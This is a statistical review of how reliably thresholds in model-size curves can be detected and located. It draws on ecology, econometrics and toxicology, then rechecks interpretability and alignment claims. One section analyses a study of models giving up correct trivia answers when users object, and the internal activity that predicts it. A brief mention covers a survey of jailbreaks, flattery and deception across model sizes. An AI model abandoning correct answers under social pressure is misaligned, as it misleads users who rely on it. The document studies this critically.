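Ecologists have tested threshold curves on much larger samples than AI researchers usually have. Larger islands tend to have more species, but among very small islands, area may make little difference. To find the area at which this changes, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *On piecewise models and species–area patterns*, fitted a straight line and 14 curves with one or two breakpoints to each of 68 data sets with at least 40 islands. They found small-island thresholds in 58 data sets (85%) using AICc (or plain AIC, in two cases) and in 46 (68%) using BIC.

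The choice of criterion alone therefore changed the result for about one in six data sets from the same islands. The direction of the difference fits the formulas, since with 40 observations the straight line's RSS has to be 1.14 times the broken line's for the broken line to win on AICc, and 1.20 times for it to win on BIC.

Both percentages probably overstate the evidence for thresholds. Gao and colleagues counted a threshold as present if any suitable curve with a breakpoint came within two points of the best score, and they gave the straight line the same allowance. By BIC, 46 of the 68 data sets counted as having a threshold and the line qualified in 31, so at least nine counted as having a threshold even though a straight line had about equal support. The line was also the only candidate without a breakpoint, so a smooth bend could have been counted as a threshold.

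A single observation can also change the shape of the best curve. For isopods (woodlice and their relatives) on islands in the Aegean Sea, the best curve levelled off among the largest islands, but it became steeper there when the researchers removed the largest island. Size series for language models are much shorter, so the largest model can affect the curve even more.

Researchers studying the pace of AI progress have added smooth curves to the comparison. They face the same statistical problem, with time instead of model size on the horizontal axis. The research group Epoch AI first compared a straight line with a broken line on 17 record-setting models released over four years. The broken line, with a breakpoint in April 2024, scored better on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). However, with only 17 models, the small-sample correction to AIC matters, and it reduces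 the broken line's lead from 5.2 points to about 1.6. Epoch AI also noted that it hadn't tested a smoothly accelerating curve.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, filled that gap with eight curves:

- a straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning models (which write out long chains of thought before answering) and for other models
- a fit that uses BIC to choose between a straight line and a broken one
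- five smooth curves that can accelerate: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola

The researchers fitted the curves to four measures of capability: a general index, the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time, a mathematics index, and an index from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. They fitted each curve to the earlier data, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated this. They decided in advance to compare the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. To see how stable the ranking was, they dropped single observations, or blocks of days for the daily data, and checked whether a different curve came first.

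Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. However, only about a year of its data came from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

On the three measures that accelerated, separate lines for reasoning models and other models performed best overall. These lines had an advantage over an ordinary broken line because the type of model determined the split, so the software didn't have to search for the date of the break. But several smooth accelerating curves also did well on each measure, and Epoch AI could not settle on one curve or a precise growth rate.

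## How precisely can a threshold be located?

Even if a threshold curve outperforms every smooth alternative, the study still has to estimate the model size at which the threshold lies. The precision of that estimate depends on whether the curve jumps or bends there.

### A jump has no position inside its bracket

If a 13B model lacks an ability, a 22B model has it, and nobody tested a size in between, then a jump at 14B and a jump at 21B predict the same scores for all the tested models and have the same RSS. *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap* (Seijo and Sen, 2011) explains that the fit changes only when the breakpoint passes an observation, so a whole interval of breakpoints ties for best. Software still prints one number. Seijo and Sen take the smallest of the tied values, while other analysts take the midpoint, which here would be about 17B on a logarithmic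 axis. Both choices are conventions, and neither locates the threshold more precisely than between 13B and 22B.

A valid 95% interval for a jump therefore can't be narrower than the bracket. A ratio is the clearest way to report its width:

| Largest size without the ability | Smallest size with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 13B | 22B | 1.7 |
| 3B | 7B | 2.3 |
| 13B | 70B | 5.4 |
| 13B | 175B | 13.5 |

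The last row is the bracket for GPT-3's three-digit addition, if having the ability means being right most of the time.

When a paper reports that an ability "emerges at 22B", 22B is the top of the bracket, and "between 13B and 22B" would be accurate. Without noise, the jump may be below the reported size but not above it, so the shorthand can only overstate the threshold. It can also make two studies seem to disagree. If the jump is at 15B, a team that tested 13B and 22B will report 22B, while a team that tested 13B and 70B will report 70B.

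Noise can widen the interval to several brackets. Suppose the score jumps by 20 points and we know the average score on each side of the jump. The model just above the jump appears to belong below it if it scores more than 10 points under the upper average. If training runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, this happens 16% of the time, and the model just below the jump is equally likely to appear to belong above it. The true bracket then fails to give the best fit at least 29% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that minimum falls to about 5%.

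An interval that allows for such errors has to include the neighbouring brackets, and the size ratios of the brackets multiply. In the Qwen2.5 series, the step from 3B to 7B is a factor of 2.3, but adding one bracket on each side widens the interval to 1.5B to 14B, a factor of 9.3.

The six Qwen scores in *Delulu* have this problem. Moving the jump from its best-fitting bracket, 0.5B to 1.5B, to the next one, 1.5B to 3B, raises the RSS only from 254 to 326. This increase of 72 is smaller than the noise variance implied by the best fit, about 85, so even someone who was sure that the scores jump could hardly rule out the second bracket.

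### Profile intervals for kinks

The two lines that form a kink can meet between two tested sizes, so some breakpoints within a bracket can fit the scores better than others. The exceptions are the gap between the two smallest sizes and the gap between the two largest. A breakpoint in either gap has only one model on one side of it, and the line on that side can always pass exactly through that model's score, so every breakpoint in the gap fits equally well.

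The profile method finds an interval for a kink as follows:

1. Fix the breakpoint at some size c.
2. Fit the rest of the broken line (its starting level and two slopes) by least squares, and record the RSS.
3. Repeat this for closely spaced values of c across the whole range, and find the smallest RSS.
4. Keep every c whose RSS is at most (1 + F/(n − 4)) times the smallest.

Here n is the number of model sizes, 4 is the number of fitted constants, including the breakpoint, and F is the 95th percentile of the F-distribution with 1 and n − 4 degrees of freedom. The kept values form an approximate 95% interval.

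| Sizes | F | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 161.4 | 162 |
| 6 | 18.5 | 10.3 |
| 7 | 10.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 4.8 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 4.2 | 1.16 |

A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, wherever its breakpoint is, so if the straight line's RSS is within the limit, the interval covers the entire range. With five sizes, the method can exclude a breakpoint only if the straight line's RSS is more than 162 times the best broken line's, so it will usually exclude none.

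Six model sizes are not much better. For the *Delulu* scores, the best broken line has an RSS of 49, so the limit for the 95% interval is about 500. Even a straight line is under that limit, with an RSS of 190, so the interval for the kink covers the whole range from 0.5B to 32B.

Seven sizes can be enough if the kink is sharp and the noise is low. Suppose models of 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B, 16B, 32B and 64B score 10, 12, 9, 11, 30, 48 and 71. These are some of the RSS values from step 2:

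| Breakpoint | RSS | Within the limit of 40? |
|---|---|---|
| 5B | 78 | No |
| 6B | 32 | Yes |
| 8.5B (best) | 9.2 | Yes |
| 10B | 18 | Yes |
| 12B | 51 | No |

The interval runs from about 5.7B to 11.4B, a factor of two. This is a favourable case, because the scores lie within about 2 points of the fitted lines while the upper line rises by about 20 points per doubling.

Repeated training runs help locate a threshold, just as they help test for one. If the noise variance σ² is already known from such runs, the interval includes every breakpoint whose RSS is within 3.84σ² of the smallest, and the multiplier is no longer needed. In the earlier example, five evenly spaced models scored 10, 10, 10, 30 and 50, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The RSS can then exceed the smallest by up to 15.4, and the interval extends 0.4 of a step on either side of the third model. If each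 model is twice as large as the one before, the model size at the top of the interval is 1.7 times the size at the bottom.

All these intervals depend on the assumption that the true curve is a broken line. If it is a smooth bend, a narrow interval only locates the best-fitting corner.

### Why standard intervals fail

The textbook 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. It assumes that a plot of the residual sum of squares (RSS) against the breakpoint is shaped like a parabola around its minimum, and the curvature there determines the standard error. For a jump, the plot is flat between tested sizes and changes only at those sizes, so there is no curvature to measure. For a kink, the plot has corners at the tested sizes, is flat in the two outermost gaps, and may have a second low point. With many sizes, the plot around a kink approaches a parabola, but a handful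 of sizes is too few to rely on that.

With more data, estimates of a jump's position also improve faster than estimates of a kink's position. Grønneberg and colleagues show that with n observations spread along the axis, the error in a jump's position shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while errors in the levels on either side of it shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The error in a kink's position also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the error in position therefore takes about twice as many observations for a jump and four times as many for a kink. The jump is easier to locate because models just before and just after it differ by its full height, while models on either side of a kink hardly differ.

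These rates apply to observations at new model sizes. Repeating runs at the same sizes can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong bracket for a jump, but it can't narrow the bracket. For a kink with at least two sizes on each side, repeated runs narrow the interval because they determine the two lines, and so their crossing point, more precisely.

Many researchers use the bootstrap instead of formulas for standard errors. In the ordinary version, they draw observations at random from the original data, with replacement, until they have a new data set of the same size, and then refit the curve. They repeat this thousands of times, and the spread of the refitted breakpoints gives the interval. Another common version keeps each observation's position on the axis and reshuffles the residuals, which are the distances between the scores and the fitted curve.

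Seijo and Sen present strong evidence that neither the ordinary bootstrap nor the version that reshuffles residuals works for jumps, even with unlimited data. The estimated position depends on the few observations nearest the jump, and resampling can repeat or omit those but can't show what other observations might have fallen there. In their simulations, 95% intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contained the true jump only 79% to 83% of the time, and increasing the sample from 50 observations to 500 did not help. Intervals from the residual version contained it 73% to 90% of the time.

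Seijo and Sen also tested a smoothed bootstrap, which draws new positions from a smooth estimate of how the original ones were distributed. Its intervals contained the jump 93% to 96% of the time. But the method suits observations that fall at random along the axis. A developer chooses a few model sizes deliberately, so there is no natural distribution of sizes to draw from.

The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable with very few models. If only the two largest of five models pass, about 58% of resamples will leave out at least one of the two models that define the bracket (the largest that fails and the smallest that passes), and 9% will contain only passes or only failures, so they have no jump to locate. Reshuffling residuals instead fails when the scores lie close to the two levels, because every refit then puts the jump in the same bracket and the software reports the same conventional value.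 The resulting interval has zero width, even though the jump could be anywhere in the bracket.

### Small jumps and false locations

Economists have studied the closely related problem of estimating when a series such as economic growth changes suddenly. Their estimates can be poor even in simulations with far more observations than a typical series of model sizes has.

In *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models*, Baek (2020) simulated 100 observations whose average changed after the thirtieth. The data imitated quarterly US growth, and the average fell by 0.29 percentage points, about a third of the noise of 0.8 points. Across 2,000 simulations, the least-squares estimates of the change point clustered near the first and last observations.

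This happens because a breakpoint near one end leaves only a few observations on one side. Their average is noisy, so it can differ a lot from the average of the rest by chance. In a size series, the score of the smallest or largest model could also differ from the rest by chance, which would look like a threshold next to that model.

The usual precaution is to forbid breakpoints near the ends. Baek tried excluding 10%, 15% or 20% of the series at each end, with changes of 0.2 and 0.4 times the noise, but the estimates piled up at the new boundaries. Excluding 20% made the pile-up larger. Baek proposes giving breakpoints near the ends less weight instead, which removed the pile-up and left a single peak at the true location. The weights can also be read as a prior belief that a change is less likely near the ends. That assumption could be harmful for language models, since new abilities may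 well appear between the two largest sizes.

Intervals can fail even when the estimate is reasonable. *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Structural Change Models* (Casini and Perron, 2019) compares several ways of constructing a 95% interval for the date of a jump, using 5,000 simulated series of 100 observations for each setting. The results below are for a jump after the thirty-fifth observation. "Standard" is a widely used method from 1997, and "new" is the paper's own method, which keeps the most probable dates even if they don't form one continuous stretch.

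| Jump, relative to noise | Standard: contains the jump | Standard: average length | New: contains the jump | New: average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84% | 66 | 96% | 74 |
| 0.6 | 85% | 42 | 95% | 62 |
| 1 | 90% | 19 | 95% | 34 |
| 1.5 | 94% | 9 | 95% | 12 |
| 2 | 96% | 6 | 97% | 6 |

For the smallest jump, the standard interval covered two-thirds of the series and still missed the true location 16% of the time. When the noise varied from one observation to the next, it missed 31% of the time. The new method's interval contained the true location close to 95% of the time in all cases, but for small jumps it did so by covering most of the series.

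In one of Casini and Perron's simulated series, the break came after observation 35, but least squares estimated it at 70. The standard interval covered 55 observations and missed the true location. The new method's interval had two pieces, 1 to 12 and 18 to 100, which included the true location but excluded few others.

In these series, a threshold can be located only to a gap between neighbouring observations, so the interval lengths in the table are roughly the number of gaps where it could lie. Even when the jump was twice as large as the noise, the interval contained about six gaps. Many reported thresholds in language models have larger jumps relative to the noise, and then the distance between tested sizes is the main limit on precision. But if runs near the threshold split into successes and failures, the jump can be only about twice as large as the noise there.

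### Thresholds in lakes and toxicology

Ecologists look for thresholds to decide how much pollution a habitat can take. In *Statistical methods for estimating ecological breakpoints and prediction intervals*, Tomal and Ciborowski used data from about 150 Canadian lakes to study how phosphorus affects cyanobacteria, which can form toxic blooms. They plotted both quantities on logarithmic axes and fitted a broken line with two kinks.

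The lower kink, where the amount of cyanobacteria starts to rise faster, was at about 16 micrograms of phosphorus per litre (1.212 on the log scale). The 95% interval was 10.6 to 25.1 micrograms per litre (1.026 to 1.399). Even with about 150 observations and a slope that nearly tripled at the kink, from 1.2 to 3.3, the interval spanned a factor of 2.4, about the ratio between a 7B model and a 3B model. The lakes were very varied, and a series of model sizes with little noise could locate a threshold more precisely, as the seven-model example did.

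Even this interval depends on the kinks being real. An earlier analysis of the lake data (Beaulieu et al., 2014) concluded that straight-line models explained the pattern better.

Tomal and Ciborowski also propose a method that seems to give narrower intervals. It fits separate broken lines to the low, middle and high parts of the data, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and treats the range of their breakpoints as an 80% confidence interval. For 30 wetlands on the Great Lakes, this gave 0.233 to 0.284 on a scale of farming intensity, compared with a conventional 95% interval of 0.196 to 0.331. But a confidence interval should measure how far the estimate would move with a different sample of wetlands, and the range across percentiles instead shows whether healthy and unhealthy wetlands have the same breakpoint.

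Ecotoxicologists have a problem even closer to that of model sizes, because they choose a few concentrations of a pollutant and count how many organisms survive at each. Krull (2020), in *Comparing statistical analyses to estimate thresholds in ecotoxicology*, simulated 36,000 such experiments, each with 180 organisms. Half of the data sets had a true threshold at a concentration of 20%, below which the pollutant did no harm. The other half followed a smooth S-curve. Each experiment used either five concentrations with three groups of organisms at each or fifteen concentrations with one group at each, plus an unpolluted control.

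Krull compared three methods of estimating the threshold with a simpler quantity, the EC5, which is the concentration at which a fitted S-curve predicts a 5% effect. When survival fell gently or moderately above the threshold, the EC5 was usually closer to the true threshold than the threshold methods were, even though an S-curve has no threshold. In one example with a gentle slope, a threshold model estimated the threshold at 39% when the true value was 20%. When survival fell steeply, two of the three threshold methods did better than the EC5, which tended to be too low, at about 17%.

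The third method, a broken line, also didn't reliably distinguish data with a threshold from data without one. On steep curves with a true threshold, AICc selected the broken line over a smooth curve in 74% of data sets with five concentrations and 93% with fifteen. On steep curves without a threshold, it selected the broken line in 80% with five and 92% with fifteen, so the fitted breakpoint in those cases gives a precise-looking location for a threshold that doesn't exist.

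Krull also found that, for every slope, the concentration with a 50% effect was easier to estimate than the one with a 5% effect. The curve is steep in the middle, so a small error in the measured effect changes the estimated concentration only slightly. Near the bottom, where the curve is flatter, the same error changes the estimate much more. For language models, the size at which a fitted curve reaches half its ceiling should likewise be easier to estimate than the size at which the ability first appears, provided that some of the tested models score between the bottom and top of the curve.

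## How strong are the thresholds reported in interpretability research?

Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model instead of its test scores. Two of their threshold claims have enough published figures to recheck. One is that a network's internal values change suddenly at 6.7B parameters. The other is that a signal for giving in to users appears between 3B and 7B.

### Outlier features at 6.7B

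At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in a typical 6.7B model. Outlier features are a few positions in this list, called dimensions, where the values are far larger than elsewhere. They reduce the accuracy of quantisation, which saves memory by storing numbers in fewer bits. A simple 8-bit scheme divides the range from zero to the largest value into 127 steps. If the largest value is 3.5, each step is about 0.03. An outlier of 60 widens each step to about 0.47, so every value below about 0.24 rounds to zero.

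*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. It reported a sudden shift between 6B and 6.7B parameters, where the share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100% and the share of affected token positions rose from 35% to 75%.

They tested ten models: four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, five that Meta trained with its Fairseq software, and GPT-J from EleutherAI. Their appendix lists the figures for each:

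| Model | Size | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Median outlier magnitude | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 25% | 6% | 7 | 33.5 |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25% | 22% | 23 | 25.7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 29% | 18% | 7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 31% | 16% | 6 | 22.6 |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 64% | 47% | 21 | 15.9 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 41% | 35% | 9 | 21.0 |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 52% | 18% | 16 | 14.4 |
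| GPT-J | 6.0B | 62% | 28% | 17 | 13.8 |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 100% | 75% | 40 | 13.3 |
| Fairseq | 13B | 100% | 73% | 58 | 12.5 |

The 6.0B model is GPT-J and the 6.7B model is from the Fairseq series, so they differ in developer and training software as well as size. The appendix also gives slightly lower figures for GPT-J than the main text does, 62% and 28% instead of 65% and 35%. Mixing sources was meant to rule out software bugs and was a sensible way to do so, but it makes the location of the shift unreliable. The training recipe clearly affects outliers. At nearly the same size, the 1.3B Fairseq model has them in 64% of its layers and the 1.5B GPT-2 model in 41%. Even the 125M Fairseq model has larger outliers than any GPT-2 model.

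Within the Fairseq series, the bracket runs from 2.7B to 6.7B, a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.1. A straight line fits the share of affected layers in these five models better than any jump (RSS 602 against 798). For token positions and outlier magnitude, a jump in that bracket fits better than a line, with an RSS about 2.7 and 3.5 times smaller. Something may well change between 2.7B and 6.7B, but the evidence is five models, each trained once. Dettmers and colleagues gave no error bars, explaining that they tested several sizes instead of repeating any one of them.

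The practical damage in the Fairseq series didn't begin at 6.7B either. One common 8-bit method raised perplexity by 10 at 125M, 0.91 at 1.3B, 0.55 at 2.7B, 0.83 at 6.7B and 4.03 at 13B.

Dettmers and colleagues were more cautious about the role of model size than many later accounts of their work, and described size as only one of many factors. They also plotted the outliers against perplexity, found a smooth exponential curve, and concluded that "there is nothing sudden about emergence". They suggested that trends in small models might give early warning of emergence.

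However, ten models are no better evidence for a smooth curve than for a jump. GPT-J and the 6.7B Fairseq model have perplexities only 0.5 apart, so the largest rise still occurs between two neighbouring points.

The evidence that outliers matter is much stronger because it comes from an intervention. Setting at most seven outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%.

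### Changing the recipe at a fixed size

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested whether training choices could explain the problem. They kept the architecture fixed, trained models from scratch and varied the settings. At 410M parameters, quantisation did very little harm, so they ran the main comparison at 6B:

- **Weight decay**, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, reduced the harm. Models lost 1.36% of their performance after 8-bit quantisation with a weight decay of 0.001, but only 0.09% with 0.1.
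- **Number format** also mattered. Models trained in fp16, a 16-bit format with a narrow range, suffered more than models trained in bf16, which has a wider range.
- **Dropout**, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, increased the harm.
- **Gradient clipping**, which limits unusually large training updates, reduced it.

They then used the most favourable settings to train models up to 52B. Their paper's figures for the effect of quantisation on the 52B model range from a 0.26% loss to a 0.08% gain, depending on the passage. On three of the same tasks, Meta's OPT-66B lost about 42%. A model can therefore be far larger than 6.7B without having the quantisation problem that outliers were supposed to cause.

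This refutes the idea that size alone makes the problem inevitable, but an unfavourable training recipe could still have a threshold. Ahmadian and colleagues compared settings only up to 6B, just below the supposed threshold, and trained larger models only with the favourable recipe. They also mostly measured the damage from quantisation rather than the outliers themselves. None of the variants they analysed had a dimension that met the original cutoff of 6, and adapted versions of the outlier count did not clearly track the damage.

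*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) fills part of the first gap by comparing two network designs at 7B. It measures outliers by kurtosis, which is 1 if all dimensions are equally active and equals the number of dimensions if a single one dominates. Average kurtosis went above 600 with a standard design but stayed below 10 with a redesigned network that lacks the usual normalisation layers, and the redesigned network learned to predict text equally well. The 7B models trained on only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen in a full training run. At 1.2B, though, the redesigned network kept its lower kurtosis through 90 billion tokens of training.

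He and colleagues also found that 8-bit quantisation severely damaged a standard model of only 125M parameters. Its perplexity rose from 16.0 to 63.4, although the second figure varied widely with the text used to set the rounding. With their new design and a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), perplexity rose only from 14.71 to 14.87. So outliers can do serious damage in a model more than fifty times smaller than 6.7B, and a 7B model can largely avoid them.

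### What a single recipe shows

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) has the longest series from one recipe, with nine Pythia models from 14M to 12B parameters. It examines massive activations, a closely related phenomenon in which single values are far larger than the rest. These are usually defined as values above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

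The ratio of the largest value to the median was 83 at 14M, 2,350 at 1.4B and 3,200 at 12B. It rose steeply up to 1B, levelled off, and rose again beyond 6B. By the usual definition, massive activations are absent at 14M and present at 1.4B. But a few values already dominated in the same way at 14M, so Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues dropped the fixed cutoff and described the emergence as gradual. The later rise came at roughly the sizes where Dettmers's group saw a shift, but only two of the nine models are larger than 6B.

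Training length can produce a similar change without any change in size. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) ranked activation values by magnitude and measured the largest gap between neighbours. In Pythia 410M, the value above the gap was at first barely larger than the one below it, but about 17 times larger by the end of training. The researchers also trained smaller models, and warn that comparing these with Pythia mixes the effects of size and training length.

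Experiments by McClendon and colleagues support the earlier finding about weight decay. When they removed it partway through training, the typical size of the activations kept rising instead of falling. The peak of the massive activations was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the weight decay would halve the peak. Three training runs of Pythia 410M with different random seeds had no overlap in their three largest dimensions, and the number of such dimensions also varied. McClendon and colleagues also mention a 1.4B model that another group trained on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers, by choosing a different optimiser.

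Differences between released models can be much larger than any effect of size in Pythia. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations in Qwen2.5 1.5B are around 8,000, while those in Llama 3 8B and a 7B OLMo model reach only 30 to 40. Someone who plotted these three models by size might conclude that massive activations disappear as models grow.

The original data support the claim that outliers spread to every layer somewhere between 2.7B and 6.7B parameters in one series of models from Meta. The 6.7B figure is not a property of language models in general.

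### The capitulation direction

The study of capitulation was better designed for a threshold claim because Aamir and Bin Adil fixed their cutoff in advance and tested two model families separately. They drew trivia questions from a pool of 568 and objected to each model's first answer in one of four ways: plainly, by citing an authority, by expressing distress, or by appealing to what other people think. Each type of objection had five wordings.

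They recorded the model's internal activity just before its second reply. For each question on which the model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, they subtracted its average activity when it held firm from its average when it gave in. The average of these differences is a direction, a pattern of activity that should be stronger when the model is about to give in. To test it, they left out each question in turn, recalculated the direction from the others, and scored the question they had left out.

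To pass, a model had to score above both the 0.70 cutoff and the shuffled-label baseline, which was two standard deviations above the average score with shuffled labels.

| Model | Usable questions | AUROC | Shuffled baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | Pass |
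| Qwen2.5 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | Pass |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | Fail |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | Fail |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | Pass |

As a positive control, they used the same method to find a direction for whether the user had objected at all. This direction scored 1.000 in all eight models, so the method can find a strong signal even in the smallest. They infer that the five failing models lack the signal being tested, rather than that the method missed it, although four of the five had a weak signal. An objection is also easy to detect, so a perfect score on it doesn't show that the method could reliably find a moderate signal with 17 to 84 questions.

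### Does a step fit better?

For the five Qwen models, a step between 3B and 7B fits better than a straight line against the logarithm of size, with a residual sum of squares of 0.0037 compared with 0.0125. AICc is undefined for a step with only five sizes, so we can't use it to judge whether the better fit justifies the extra parameter. If we shuffled the scores randomly among the sizes, a step up or down would fit at least this well one time in five.

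The shuffled baselines give a rough measure of the noise. If shuffled scores average 0.5, their standard deviation is half the distance from 0.5 to the baseline, which is 0.036 for Qwen 3B, 0.037 for 7B and 0.059 for 14B, for example. A straight line fitted with more weight on the more precise scores has a chi-squared misfit of 6.6, below the 0.05 cut-off of 7.8. A flat line has a misfit of 12.0, above its cut-off of 9.5. The Qwen scores are therefore evidence that scores change with model size, but they can't rule out a steady rise. Including run-to-run variation, which this calculation ignores, would make a steady rise even harder to rule out.

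The Llama scores rise gradually rather than in a step, by 0.054 per doubling of size between 1B and 3B and by 0.039 per doubling between 3B and 8B. A straight line has a residual sum of squares about 17 times smaller than the best step, although any smooth curve can fit three points easily.

Multiplying the ordering test's probabilities for the two families, 1/10 and 1/3, gives 1/30, or about 0.03. That is reasonable evidence that larger models are more likely to pass. However, this calculation counts the three related Llamas as separate training runs. Leaving out the 0.5B Qwen model for lack of data also raises the probability to 1/18. Aamir and Bin Adil restrict their confirmatory claims to the four models in their original plan, two from each family. For those four, the same calculation gives 1/4, which is much weaker evidence.

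Two of the three passes were also narrow. Llama 8B cleared the cutoff by 0.010 and Qwen 14B by 0.020, less than their noise estimates of 0.051 and 0.059. Qwen 1.5B scored 0.632 in this study but 0.582 in an earlier one by the same researchers, which used fewer questions and one wording for each type of objection. That difference of 0.050 for the same model is larger than either margin. Either pass could easily become a failure if the test were repeated with new questions.

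### Does the direction affect behaviour?

Aamir and Bin Adil then removed (ablated) the direction from the activity of three models and counted how often the models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | AUROC | Rate before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
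| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

The direction does seem to influence Qwen 7B, because removing it prevented about a quarter of these reversals. Aamir and Bin Adil also argue that how far a direction clears the cutoff predicts whether removing it changes behaviour. Three models are weak evidence for this, and the effects don't follow the predicted order, since the estimated reduction was larger for Qwen 1.5B than for Llama 8B.

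The ablations also don't establish a difference between small and large Qwen models. The interval for Qwen 1.5B includes a reduction larger than the one estimated for Qwen 7B, and the two estimates differ by 2.7 points, about one standard error of the difference. Qwen 14B would have been a useful fourth case. It passed, so the original plan required testing it, but the researchers postponed that run because of a spending limit they had also set in advance.

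The score may partly reflect the type of objection. Each question had only one conversation per type, so whenever a model gave in once and held firm once on the same question, the two objections were of different types. If plain objections make a model give in more often than emotional ones, a pattern that only identifies the type of objection will help predict whether the model gives in. The two types had significantly different effects in all three models that passed, but in only one of the five that failed.

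Aamir and Bin Adil found signs of this problem in the earliest layer, where a model has barely begun to process the text. To check this, they calculated a separate direction for each type of objection. All 46 comparisons between these directions were positive, which suggests that the main direction isn't simply a detector of objection types. But the comparisons don't show how much of each score comes from the wording.

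The same study contains a clearer effect of size. For each model, the researchers divided the rate at which objections made it abandon right answers by the rate at which objections made it correct wrong ones. As model size increased, this ratio fell from 5.0 to 3.9, 1.8, 0.9 and 0.7 in the Qwen models, and from 3.6 to 2.5 and 1.0 in the Llamas. If size had no effect, the probability that five ratios would fall at every step is 1/120. This trend has no visible threshold, and it is better supported than the threshold in the paper's title.

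Aamir and Bin Adil state many of the main limits. They claim the step only for Qwen, and across both families they claim only that a usable direction appears somewhere between 3B and 7B or 8B. They note that the lower score at 14B may reflect a lack of data, since that model gave in least often, and that their AUROC scores have no confidence intervals. The data support this narrower claim for these models at this cutoff, but not the introduction's stronger claim of a threshold.

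### Reporting a size trend without a threshold

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal activity from one input to another and measure how much the output changes. Copying along one well-chosen direction can change the output more than copying the whole state, because the rest of the state can shift the output in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz asked whether this difference grows with model size.

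They compared models only within the same family, on the same tasks, and at the point just before the model produces its output. For each task, they divided the largest effect of any single direction by the effect of copying the whole state. They calculated the median change in this ratio from one model size to another, with a 95% interval from resampling the tasks.

| Family | Sizes compared | Median change in the ratio | 95% interval |
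|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M to 1B | +8.3% | 5.2% to 11.3% |
| Pythia | 410M to 6.9B | +23.9% | 20.3% to 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 1.5B | +4.8% | 2.5% to 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 7B | +30.1% | 25.1% to 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B to 32B | +18.0% | 10.6% to 22.7% |
| Llama | 1B to 3B | +2.4% | 0.6% to 4.3% |
| Llama | 1B to 8B | +41.4% | 34.9% to 54.7% |

Almost all the growth in the Llama figures happens between 3B and 8B. Tanyel and Ayvaz looked for other differences between the models instead of presenting this as a threshold. Besides the shared origin of the Llamas, they point out that the smaller Llama and Qwen models use the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them, while the larger ones have separate sets. Pythia uses separate sets at every size, and its ratio grew at a similar rate per doubling across both intervals. They also report that the growth between the two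 smaller sizes in Qwen and Llama disappears when the tasks from one benchmark are excluded.

Their intervals account for variation from the choice of tasks but not from run to run. The order of the models is better evidence for a claim about size in general. The ratio rose at every step across three Pythia sizes and four Qwen sizes. If size had no effect, the probability of this would be 1/6 × 1/24 = 1/144.

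## How strong are the thresholds reported in alignment research?

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, also relies on comparisons of only a few model sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) surveys how risks such as jailbreaks, flattery and deception change with model size. Most of the comparisons it covers used two to five sizes from one model family. It also repeats one of the field's best-known thresholds, that moral self-correction "emerges at 22B parameters".

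### Moral self-correction at 22B

The figure comes from Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They asked whether a model gives less biased answers when a user simply tells it to avoid bias. They tested eight sizes: 810M, 1.6B, 3.5B, 6.4B, 13B, 22B, 52B and 175B. Each size had one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. There were three experiments:

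- **Stereotypes:** The model answered questions such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, when the text didn't say. The bias score is 1 if every answer follows a negative stereotype and 0 if there is no bias.
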